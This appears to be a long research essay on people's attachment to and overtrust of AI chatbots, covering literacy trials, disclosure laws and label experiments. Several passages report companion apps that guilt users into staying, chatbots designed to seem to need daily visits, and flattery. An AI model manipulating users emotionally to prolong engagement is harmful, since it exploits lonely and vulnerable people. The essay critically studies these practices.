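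ChatGPT users had a similar experience in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Some said they had lost a friend. After many complaints, which Platformer covered in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the company soon gave paying subscribers access to the old model again. But people complained for different reasons. A novelist who had spent months learning to get good prose out of GPT-4o could be furious about losing it without having been attached to it. The complaints also don't show how much the users knew about language models, so they aren't evidence of how that knowledge affects people's feelings about a model.

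On 2 August 2025, about 200 people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet in a San Francisco warehouse. Anthropic had retired the language model twelve days earlier. The guests probably knew more than most people about how such models work. Robison (2025), in *Claude Fans Threw a Funeral for Anthropic's Retired AI Model*, reports that they included employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. People left flowers, feathers and a bottle of ranch dressing at the feet of a mannequin representing the model, and the evening ended with a ritual to bring it back to life. In one eulogy, an organiser said Claude had persuaded her to leave college and move to the city, and wondered whether everything about her was "downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet".

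It is hard to know how much of this was grief. The salad dressing suggests that the funeral was partly a joke, and many guests may have come for the party. But some of the people involved seem to have been sincere. The organiser was describing a decision that had changed her life, and one of the hosts later helped to build a way of talking to the model after its retirement.

Robison concludes that such devotion makes sense only if people believe there is something alive in the machine. The father and his knight are a counterexample, and people also cry over novels without believing the characters are alive. Her conclusion fits another of her examples, Peter Steinberger, even less well. Steinberger, an engineer in Vienna who was recovering from drug addiction, told her that he had to use some of the methods from his recovery to stop coding with Claude and get some sleep. He compared AI agents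 to slot machines, because there is always "just one more prompt". Gamblers can have trouble leaving a slot machine without thinking it is alive, and nothing Steinberger told her suggests that he was fond of Claude.

Technical knowledge can also change how people think about a model's retirement. *In remembrance of Sonnet 3.6*, a tribute to another Claude model, argues that shutting down a model is more like an easily reversible coma than death, because the model still exists and someone could run it again. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* partly supports this. It repeats the company's commitment to preserve its models' numerical settings, and lists the loss to users who value particular models as a disadvantage of retiring them. Users who know this have an accurate reason to grieve less, though it is not much comfort if the company never runs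 the model again.

Others use technical findings to argue for keeping a model they are attached to. The 2026 petition *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5* cites research in which Anthropic identified 171 "emotion vectors" inside that model, including one for "loving". These are patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotions and influence what the model writes. The petition argues that if the research is significant, Anthropic should keep the model available. Such a pattern can make a model write lovingly without the model feeling love, so the research doesn't show that Claude cares about its users. But learning that the model has a "loving" pattern could easily make it harder for someone already attached to give it up.

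## Lessons and training

The engineer who fell for Charlotte had learned about language models on his own, and nobody had taught him what to do if he became fond of one. A course can cover this and give people something to practise. Researchers have tested courses and shorter lessons on pupils, students and adults. They have mostly measured knowledge, anthropomorphism and how people handle wrong answers, and have paid much less attention to attachment.

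### Students who rejected right answers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small randomised trial in Estonia. In the trial, 19 students in their last year of school read a text that explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on how to use it. Another 17 students read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good at.

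All the students then got eight maths puzzles, each with a real answer from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Four answers were right and four were wrong. The students decided whether to use each one.

| | Full explanation | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second row was statistically significant. Some of the wrong answers contained obvious errors. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object on a scale weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion.

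A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The students who read the full explanation made good decisions 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The explanation would do more harm with a more reliable chatbot, because more of the answers that students rejected would be right. If p is the proportion of right answers, the change in good decisions, in percentage points, is

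7.2 × (1 − p) − 17.7 × p

This is about −5 when 50% of the answers are right, as in the trial, and about −15 when 90% are right. On these figures, the text would help only if the chatbot were wrong more than 70% of the time.

These figures are very uncertain because the trial had so few students. It could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the text may have reduced overtrust by less than that. Rejecting a right answer also had worse consequences than it would in real life. Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options that students saw after rejecting it, so a suspicious student couldn't work through the puzzle and come back to it. At home, the same student could return to the answer after perhaps ten minutes of work.

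Thinking for longer didn't clearly help either. Students who took more time over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. They seem to have become more suspicious in general without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They also cite Morrill and Noetel, who reported in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. These experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also covered when to be careful, which a general account of next-token prediction doesn't.

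Urging people to be sceptical seems to be a poor substitute. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI system that the researchers deliberately made worse as the experiment went on. Calls for scepticism didn't improve performance and tended to make it worse.

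An Australian trial tested a more specific lesson. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues studied 592 adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some of them saw an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it riskier questions averaged about 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. Their intention to ask low-risk questions didn't change. The lesson may have worked because deciding that a question is too risky to ask is easier than spotting an error in a fluent answer. But the trial measured intentions, and a parent whose child has a fever at night may still ask.

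### A workshop with practice

The best result for a school lesson comes from a two-hour workshop at a French school, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). The workshop taught pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models generate text and why they get things wrong. In small groups, the pupils then read a prompt, predicted whether it would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

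Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out something important. The workshop group accepted 52% of the poor prompts and the others 67%, while both groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After accepting a poor prompt, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59% of the time and the others 28%. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

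These pupils seem to have become choosier, whereas the Estonian students became more suspicious of everything. But Clerc and colleagues didn't compare the workshop with a lecture without the exercises, so practice may not explain the difference. The French workshop also lasted about 28 times as long as the average student spent reading the Estonian text.

The pupils answered questions about their trust in ChatGPT, its usefulness and four related topics before and after the workshop, and none of the six scores changed reliably. The scores were almost uncorrelated with pupils' performance on the science problems (r = 0.01). A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have found no effect of the workshop. Knowledge can therefore change how people use a chatbot without changing how much they say they trust it.

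The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may already have been better at science. Of the pupils who attended, 27 missed the test. The analysis also treated pupils as separate individuals, although whole classes had the same teachers and workshop. This can make a result look more certain than it is.

The test was also easier than real life. A vague prompt tends to produce a vague answer, which an attentive 14-year-old can notice, but a wrong answer that is confident and precise gives no such clue. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts elsewhere, recognising flattery and deciding when not to use AI at all. For someone who confides in a chatbot every night, recognising flattery and knowing when not to use AI matter most.

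### Courses that may bring people closer to chatbots

Practice with a chatbot can also make it more appealing. Han followed 23 beginners through a course that used ChatGPT to teach programming and text mining. By the end, they trusted ChatGPT more and saw its psychology as more human, but they also worried more about privacy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle-school and high-school pupils designed their own chatbots. Their self-rated understanding of AI rose by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and their awareness that chatbots make things up rose by a similar amount. Anthropomorphism also rose slightly, but this may be due to chance, and the researchers measured it with a single question.

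The pupils' confidence that they could build a trustworthy chatbot rose by one point, more than their understanding did. Some of that confidence was surely deserved, since they had just built one. But people who rate their knowledge of AI highly tend to misjudge how well they perform when using it, so a course that raises confidence more than knowledge should be monitored for this effect.

Neither study compared the learners with people who didn't take the course, so Han's beginners might have come to trust ChatGPT just as much after using it at home for the same number of hours. Still, a course on a useful product gives people many good experiences with it, and teachers can't assume the lesson on its limits will outweigh them.

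### Learning why machines seem human

A lesson can teach people about their own minds instead of the machine. Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, tested two online modules about voice assistants such as Alexa, each about 25 minutes long. The first taught 36 students Nass's theory that people treat computers as social actors. It opened with a 1944 film in which a few moving shapes seem to chase and bully each other. The second taught another 34 students about the tactics voice assistants can use to influence people, the personality traits that make people susceptible (such as loneliness), and ways to resist.

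The students rated themselves and voice assistants from 1 to 5 before and after the module:

| | First module: why machines seem human | Second module: tactics and defences |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding why assistants seem human | 3.53 to 4.13 | 3.43 to 4.22 |
| Trusting assistants with personal data | 2.29 to 1.96 | 2.35 to 1.92 |
| Finding assistants warm, likable, trustworthy and friendly | 2.68 to 2.58 | 2.77 to 2.60 |
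| Being able to recognise persuasion | 3.31 to 3.08 | 3.00 to 3.44 |
| Being able to avoid persuasion | 3.42 to 3.00 | 3.62 to 3.35 |

Understanding rose and trust fell significantly in both groups. Ratings of warmth and friendliness, which come closest to measuring feelings about the assistant, fell only slightly, and neither change was statistically significant. With about 35 students per module, the study could have missed a modest effect. Similarly, the Dutch children's beliefs about Nao changed far more than their closeness to it.

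Students who took the first module became less confident that they could avoid being persuaded. This may be a sign that the module worked, because people who have just learned that they respond to machines without noticing should be less sure of themselves. The second module made students more confident that they could recognise persuasion, but not that they could resist it. Markus and colleagues suggest that resistance takes experience and practice, and neither module provided much of either.

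The training had little to do with attachment, as one exercise shows. In a question about the risks that arise when a voice assistant seems human, the correct answers were misplaced belief, impulsive shopping and giving away personal information. The fourth option, that users might become dependent on the assistant, counted as wrong.

In *Empower the user*, Markus, Pfister and colleagues (2024) gave 180 people modules on how voice assistants work, and the participants saw the assistants as less human-like afterwards. So lessons on how a machine works and lessons on why it seems human can both lower some ratings of anthropomorphism. However, the 2025 study had no control group, and its students answered the same questions twice within about half an hour, with a lesson in between that made the desired answers fairly obvious. Most of them also used a voice assistant once a month or less, so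 they had little attachment to lose.

### Retouched photographs and paid praise

Teachers have been trying for much longer to protect people from advertising, violent films and unrealistic pictures, so there is more research on this *media literacy* teaching. Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012) combined 51 studies in *Media Literacy Interventions* and found an average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for knowledge about the media than for attitudes and behaviour. Programmes with more sessions worked better, as did those that covered fewer topics.

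A later analysis, *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024), looked at lessons about false news. The lessons improved people's ability to tell true stories from false ones by about 0.76 standard deviations, but reduced belief in the false ones by only 0.27. Again, several sessions worked better than one. These results are encouraging for lessons about overtrust, since a chatbot's false claim is a kind of misinformation. They are less relevant to attachment, because disbelieving a false headline doesn't require giving up a source of comfort.

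Retouched photographs are a better comparison, because the viewer can know that a picture is altered and still feel bad. Since 2017, French law has required a label on commercial photographs in which a model's figure has been altered. The law's reasoning resembles the argument for teaching people about chatbots: if women feel dissatisfied because they compare themselves with a body that doesn't exist, telling them it isn't real should help.

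A review by Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers (2020), *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image*, found little evidence that such labels protect viewers. Some may even backfire. In an Australian experiment by Tiggemann and colleagues (2013), labels that named the altered body part increased body dissatisfaction among women who often compared their looks with other people's. The labels presumably drew their attention to that body part.

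*Reduction of Shape and Weight Concern in Young Adolescents* (Wilksch and Wade, 2009) tested a longer course of eight interactive media literacy lessons with Australian pupils. Two and a half years later, these pupils were still less worried about their shape and weight than pupils in other classes. The effect was small, but the study is the best evidence here that teaching can produce a lasting change in feeling.

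This may be harder to apply to chatbots. Most teenagers would be glad to worry less about their weight, so the course was helping them towards something they wanted. A teacher who tries to make people less fond of their chatbots is asking them to give up something they enjoy, and they may cooperate much less.

This difficulty applies more directly to influencers, because their followers often have a parasocial relationship with them. Markus and colleagues cite earlier training on sponsored influencer posts, but it was meant to help people deal with advertising, not to make them less fond of the influencer. A follower could learn that a company had paid the influencer to praise a face cream, stop believing the praise and still watch every new video. The training would have reduced the follower's overtrust but left the attachment almost unchanged.

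### Operators who have seen the system fail

Pilots and control-room staff get far more training than chatbot users do, and they still make mistakes by following automated systems. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also found that complacency, meaning a failure to check the system often enough, appears mostly when people have several things to do at once, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

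Their explanation is that attention is limited. An operator who knows that the system can fail will still check it less if it has been right all morning and something else is going wrong. Knowing how the system works doesn't give anyone more attention. A student who asks a chatbot for help an hour before a deadline is in a similar position.

Training that lets people see a system make mistakes does seem to help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the researchers told some students that the aid could be wrong and let the others see it make mistakes. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had been told, although they still didn't check everything they should have. The experiment was small, but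 it compared seeing errors with being told about them, which the French study did not.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that explaining an AI system's recommendations doesn't, on its own, reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that measures such as delaying the advice, or having people make their own decision before they see it, can reduce overreliance. These measures work by changing when people see the advice, so they don't depend on anyone remembering a lesson.

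### Catching errors and noticing feelings

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lesson that would combine several of these approaches. The lesson borrows from "inoculation" against misinformation, in which people see a weakened form of a false claim and then learn what is wrong with it. A teacher would first explain how language models work and why they make things up. The class would then read a chatbot's analysis of *Hamlet* that was mostly accurate but discussed a scene that isn't in the play, and the teacher would point out the invention. The teacher could also warn pupils about the human tendency to see minds in things. Reinecke and colleagues say the idea still needs testing on chatbots.

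An exercise that contains only errors may teach people to see errors everywhere. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach players the tricks of misinformation, and found that the games mostly made people more likely to call *any* story false, without improving their ability to tell true from false. The Estonian students reacted to ChatGPT in a similar way. Pupils therefore probably need to practise on right answers as well, and find out afterwards which answers were right.

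Errors are also getting harder to find. Freire and colleagues discuss the view that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but not with a language model, and object that a model's accuracy can decline over a long conversation. If so, pupils might learn more from an hour with a chatbot than from a single question. But as models improve, teachers will need more skill and patience to produce a convincing mistake, and pupils may conclude that checking isn't worth the trouble because mistakes are so rare.

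The effects of inoculation can last for months, but they seem to need reinforcement. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit of one such game lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, probably because the tests served as practice. Without regular tests, much of the benefit was gone after two months. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and Puppart and Aru tested their students in the same sitting, so neither study shows whether the effects of a lesson about language models last until the end of term.

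Practice in catching errors has better support than an explanation of the mechanism alone, at least for overtrust. Similar practice for attachment would be harder to design. A pupil who accepts an invented scene in *Hamlet* can open the play and discover the mistake, which teaches her to check next time. The nurse could practise noticing when the chatbot's sympathy makes her want to keep talking, and record how she feels an hour later. But if she feels better, she hasn't discovered a mistake to learn from, and there may not have been one.

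## Machine notices, disclosure laws and responsibility

Several governments now require notices telling people that they are talking to a language model, partly because they expect people who remember that a chatbot isn't human to become less attached to it. Others recommend lessons on language models for the same reason. Few people will take a course, but many will see a notice, and it will appear while they are talking to the chatbot, when they are most likely to forget a lesson.

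### What the laws require

The table compares four sets of rules in force in December 2026. The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025), and the California wording comes from the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243. The Chinese wording comes from a complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The European rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

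| | Who must get a notice | What the notice must convey | Repeats | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user of an AI companion | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start of use (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours of continuing use | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Anyone, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; also every user the company knows is a minor | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | For minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, with advice to take a break | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if higher |
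| European Union | Everyone, unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person | The user is interacting with an AI system | None after the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China | Every user of a service that offers continuing emotional interaction | The user is interacting with an AI service and not a person | Pop-ups for users who show signs of dependence; a reminder about time every two hours | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

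New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) reports that China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 50 of the EU AI Act followed on 2 August.

If the nurse on the night bus lived in New York and used a companion app, she would see a notice at the start of her first conversation each day. In California she would probably never see one, because she is an adult and no reasonable person would mistake an app she had downloaded as a chatbot for a human. The European exception for obvious cases would probably apply to her too. For adults, the Californian and European laws therefore deal mainly with deception, such as the chatbot that wrote to the man on the dating site. New York's notice also goes to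 people who already know they are talking to a machine.

The rules are less clear if she uses a general-purpose chatbot. California's definition covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service. This definition could include ChatGPT, although most people use it for other things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the law covers, particularly general-purpose ones. China's rules leave out work assistants and question-answering services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. That distinction is hard to apply to a product that people use both for spreadsheets and for help through a divorce.

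The recurring reminders will reach very few people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would have appeared rarely, if ever. The Dutch children who met Nao heard a remark about its limits roughly every 50 seconds, about 216 times as often as a three-hour reminder. The engineer who talked to Charlotte for hours without a break might have seen a few reminders, but he knew throughout that she was an AI. California's law also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether taking a break restarts the three hours.

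All four notices inform users that they are talking to a machine. None has to explain how a language model produces its replies, or that developers trained it on judgments of which replies people prefer. New York came close to requiring a statement about the companion's capacities. A 2025 Assembly bill, quoted in plainstamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, described the companion as a computer program and added, "It is unable to feel human emotion." The section that became law requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human.

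Article 7 of China's rules commits the state to promoting AI literacy but doesn't specify what people should learn.

Enforcement differs as much as the wording. In New York, only the attorney general can sue a company over a missing notice, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, an injured user can sue. China's fines are trivial for a large company, but regulators there can also stop it from registering new users or order it to close the service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

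### What a label does to a conversation

Experiments show that labelling a message as AI-written can change how people feel when they read it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave each of them a reply from either a chatbot or a human. They separately varied what they told people about the source, so that they could distinguish the effect of the words from the effect of the label. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

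That experiment used a chatbot from 2023. Replies have improved since, but the penalty seems to remain. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which a language model wrote the replies and only the label varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and was smaller for those that just showed understanding. This makes sense, because the truth of "I feel for you" depends on who wrote it, unlike the accuracy of a summary of someone's problem.

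Some participants in these studies suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI to help write the reply, and they too felt less empathy in it. As more people use chatbots to write condolences, labeling chatbots won't stop this suspicion from making messages between people feel less empathetic.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues later measured closeness in two experiments with 492 people, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions, but only when labelled as human* (2026). Participants exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner, a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. In the more emotional conversations, participants felt closer to an AI they believed was human than to real people. They felt less close to their partner and put less effort into their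 answers when the researchers told them it was an AI. The students who discussed a desert plane crash in the 2003 study had similarly made far fewer personal remarks to a partner they believed was a computer program.

These results are the strongest evidence so far that knowing something about a chatbot weakens the bond with it. The experiments compare how close people feel to a partner they believe is human with how close they feel once they know it is an AI. But someone who opened a companion app on purpose already knows it is an AI, and a recurring reminder only repeats this. Even if learning that a partner is an AI makes people feel much less close to it, being reminded may have no further effect, or may even bring them closer.

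The nurse has always known that her chatbot is a machine, and whatever she feels for it developed with that knowledge. The active users in the trial by Chandra and colleagues also knew this from the start, and they still became more attached. The label experiments are more like Radford's example of the man in the bar than the nurse's case, because the listener's distress depended on believing the man's story.

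The label experiments also involve short exchanges with strangers. Learning that a pen pal is an AI may be disappointing after ten minutes and devastating after ten months. These results best support a notice at the first interaction, as European law requires, before people have become attached.

### Do reminders help people who already know?

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper disputing the assumption that reminding people a chatbot isn't human protects them. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they note that several studies have found people strongly attached to chatbots they know aren't human, so forgetting this can't be the main reason for the attachment.

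They also argue that a reminder may strengthen the bond. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding tends to make people feel closer to whoever they confide in.

Finally, they fear that reminders could hurt people who are already isolated. Researchers have described users who get real comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, and a notice reminds them of this. Laestadius said that telling a lonely person that their one source of support isn't human might make them "feel even more alone". The researchers suggest that, in the worst case, a reminder that the companion doesn't exist in this world could encourage suicidal thoughts about joining it. They point to a young person whose final message expressed such a wish.

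Their first point is well supported, but it doesn't settle whether reminders reduce attachment. People can know a fact without thinking about it, and a reminder works, if it works at all, by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment. Smokers know that smoking is dangerous, and a warning on the packet might still make some of them put a cigarette back. To find out whether reminders reduce attachment, researchers would have to compare people who get them with people who don't, rather than count attached users who know they are talking to a machine.

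The argument about confiding has a similar gap. Someone who already trusts the chatbot not to gossip may not confide more after repeated reminders that it is an AI. Reminders would be more likely to increase confiding among new users, who are still deciding how much to tell it. The most alarming suggestion rests largely on a single message from one person. That message is a good reason to study the risk carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder contributed, or would have contributed, to the death.

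Laestadius's own earlier research also gives a reason for some reminders. Freire and colleagues summarise a study in which she and others analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot as though it had feelings and needs, and occasionally put its needs before their own. Someone who stays up late to keep her chatbot from being lonely might be relieved to hear that it isn't waiting for her. The posts can't show how common such users are, because the researchers studied people who chose to write about their mental health in public.

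A notice that the chatbot isn't human would do little for her, however, because dogs aren't human either and still need care. She would need to hear that the software does nothing between her messages and comes to no harm if she goes to bed. That message is more specific than any of the four notices, and it avoids the dispute about whether such a system could have experiences while running. In the Dutch experiments, similarly, explicit statements about what Nao lacked changed children's beliefs a great deal.

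Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that some reminders may be useful, and Michigan State University (2026) describes them as urging researchers to find the best phrasing. They also want to know when a chatbot should hold a reminder back, since one that is harmless during a chat about football might be cruel during a conversation about a dead parent. Under American law, which requires a reminder "at least every three hours", companies can send one early, during a calm stretch, but not late.

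China's rule gives providers less discretion. When a provider notices that a user is becoming too dependent, it must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally conspicuous, that the replies are AI-generated. The most intrusive notice therefore goes to the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most fear it could harm. The rule also seems to treat dependence as the result of a mistake about what the chatbot is, although nearly all dependent users already know that it is an AI. According to Just Security, the separate two-hour reminder concerns time spent and applies to users of every age.

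A reminder to take a break could work without changing anyone's mind about chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from gambling. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is “Pop-up” Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective?*, compared 400,000 sessions from before a gambling website introduced a pop-up message with 400,000 from afterwards. The message appeared after 1,000 games in a row. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but they were a small minority of those who saw the message. A break reminder for chatbots might likewise help only a few people.

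No published trial appears to have tested recurring machine notices on people who already use companion chatbots. Such a trial could assign regular users to one of four versions of an app: no notice, "this is an AI", a statement of what the software doesn't do or need, or a suggestion to take a break. The researchers would measure distress soon after each notice and attachment a month or two later. They could also count how many people left the conversation and how many came straight back.

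Even a good trial could miss a rare harm. If a reminder triggered a crisis in one user out of 1,000, a trial of 400 users would have about a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of seeing none. The same reminder would trigger about 1,000 crises among a million similar users. Regulators would therefore need to keep collecting reports after a notice became compulsory, as they do with medicines. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. But the reports must not include anything else about users, so regulators won't be able to tell from them whether a reminder came first.

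### The argument about blame

Pierre and colleagues suggested AI literacy as a way to prevent episodes like Ms. A's, but they also considered regulation and safer products important. Critics of the emphasis on literacy argue that it shifts responsibility from the companies that build chatbots to the people who use them. Ms. A reportedly already understood the technology well, so her case seems a weak reason to recommend more AI literacy.

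Critics argue that developers have known since ELIZA that a chat window makes people imagine somebody on the other side, but use one anyway and advertise the product as an expert or a friend. Users who believe the advertising, they say, come back more often and are more likely to pay for a subscription. On this view, a user who treats the chatbot as an oracle is responding as the design and marketing encouraged her to, and describing her as uninformed hides the company's part in it.

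They compare this with gambling. The industry encouraged researchers and politicians to focus on "problem gamblers" and their weaknesses, which drew attention away from the machines and how casinos ran them. A gambler can know the exact odds on a slot machine and still lose his wages. A leaflet about probability costs the casino little and doesn't change how the machine works.

The comparison is persuasive about incentives, and the engineer Peter Steinberger made a similar one about his own trouble leaving AI agents alone. But it is less exact about how the companies make money. A casino earns more when its customers lose more. A company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee can make a good profit from someone who uses it to write three letters a week, while someone who talks to it all night costs more to serve. Companion apps have a clearer interest in attachment, because it is what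 their customers pay for.

There is evidence that some of these apps exploit it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how six companion apps responded when users said goodbye. Five used emotional pressure, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, suggesting that they would miss something, or role-playing holding them back. In experiments, such messages kept people in the conversation for longer. Freire and colleagues point out that the sixth app, Flourish, used no such pressure, so the others could have avoided it too.

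Another design makes the chatbot appear to depend on the user. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that seem to need daily visits and apps that reward frequent use with new abilities. The woman who stays up for her chatbot may have reasonably concluded that it needs her, because a company designed it to look that way. A lesson could help her recognise the trick, but it would be simpler for the company to stop using it.

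Responsibility can also end up with neither the user nor the company. Freire and colleagues warn that people who think of an AI system as an agent are tempted to blame the system itself. Saying "The AI told him to do it" makes a chatbot sound like a bad friend and leaves out the people who trained it and decided to release it. Knowing that developers reward agreeable replies helps users trace a chatbot's flattery to a decision that somebody made and could change. Users who have learned only that the chatbot predicts the next token may think nobody is responsible for the flattery.

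Educating users and regulating companies are therefore only partly alternatives, because warning people about a risk doesn't remove the duty to reduce it. The critics are right to worry that politicians may stop at the warning, since a notice or a school lesson costs companies almost nothing and lets everyone say that they have acted. But regulation can't fully replace knowledge either. No design rule will stop a chatbot from ever giving a bad answer about a drug dose, so a nurse who asks about one will still need to check the answer.

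American authorities already treat companies as responsible. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI over its chatbot in October 2026, alleging that the company had harmed children and deceived adults. The claims rest on general consumer protection law, which doesn't depend on how well a customer understands the product.

Some researchers want companies to teach people about AI through the product itself. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that people learn something from every interface, and that from most chatbots they now learn that AI cares. One of the researchers gave six chatbots the same ten prompts, including "I'm feeling lonely", and noted features that suggest a mind, such as a warm tone, a name and a memory of earlier chats. They propose designs to make it clearer what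 the system is, but they haven't tested whether these reduce attachment.

One of Bhat and Long's examples could easily give people the wrong idea of how chatbots work. They object to text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing, and write that the software has usually produced the whole reply almost at once. But a language model produces its reply one token at a time, so gradual text can be a fairly accurate picture of the process, even though it looks like typing. Showing the whole reply at once would make the chatbot seem less like a person, but it would also hide the one visible sign of how it works.

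### Changing what the chatbot does

Legislators have also begun to regulate how chatbots behave. In October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law banning a dozen chatbot features for people under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, or flatter the user. A chatbot also may not ask a child about her feelings unprompted, beyond responding directly to what she wrote, or encourage her to keep their conversations secret.

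These bans address the chatbot's manner, which attached users in the trial by Chandra and colleagues gave as the reason for their attachment. If a chatbot stops making emotional appeals, children are protected from those appeals whether or not they understand how it works.

One ban may go too far. It prevents a chatbot for minors from using any personal information, including health information, that the user mentioned in a previous session or more than twelve hours earlier. This should weaken her sense that someone knows her, which is presumably the purpose. Read literally, the ban would also stop a general chatbot from taking a 16-year-old's nut allergy into account when she asks for a recipe the next day, unless she mentions it again.

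The law also bans chatbots from deceiving minors about their "mechanical and non-sentient nature", so it treats their lack of sentience as settled even though AI researchers disagree about it. A chatbot might break the law by telling a teenager that nobody knows for certain whether such systems can feel, although a careful teacher could give the same answer. The legislators' position is still understandable, because most of the researchers surveyed in 2024 thought it very unlikely that current systems had experiences, and a chatbot that hints at its own feelings has an obvious effect on a lonely 14-year-old.

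Technology companies objected to the bill before it passed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) called its definitions vague and subjective and said they would discourage useful AI for young people. Some of the definitions are hard to apply. For example, "good question" is flattery if the question was poor, but a good tutor needs to give some praise. The attorney general can issue more detailed rules, which may help. CCIA also wanted the law to cover only children under 13, but this would exclude teenagers, who are many of the young people using AI for companionship.

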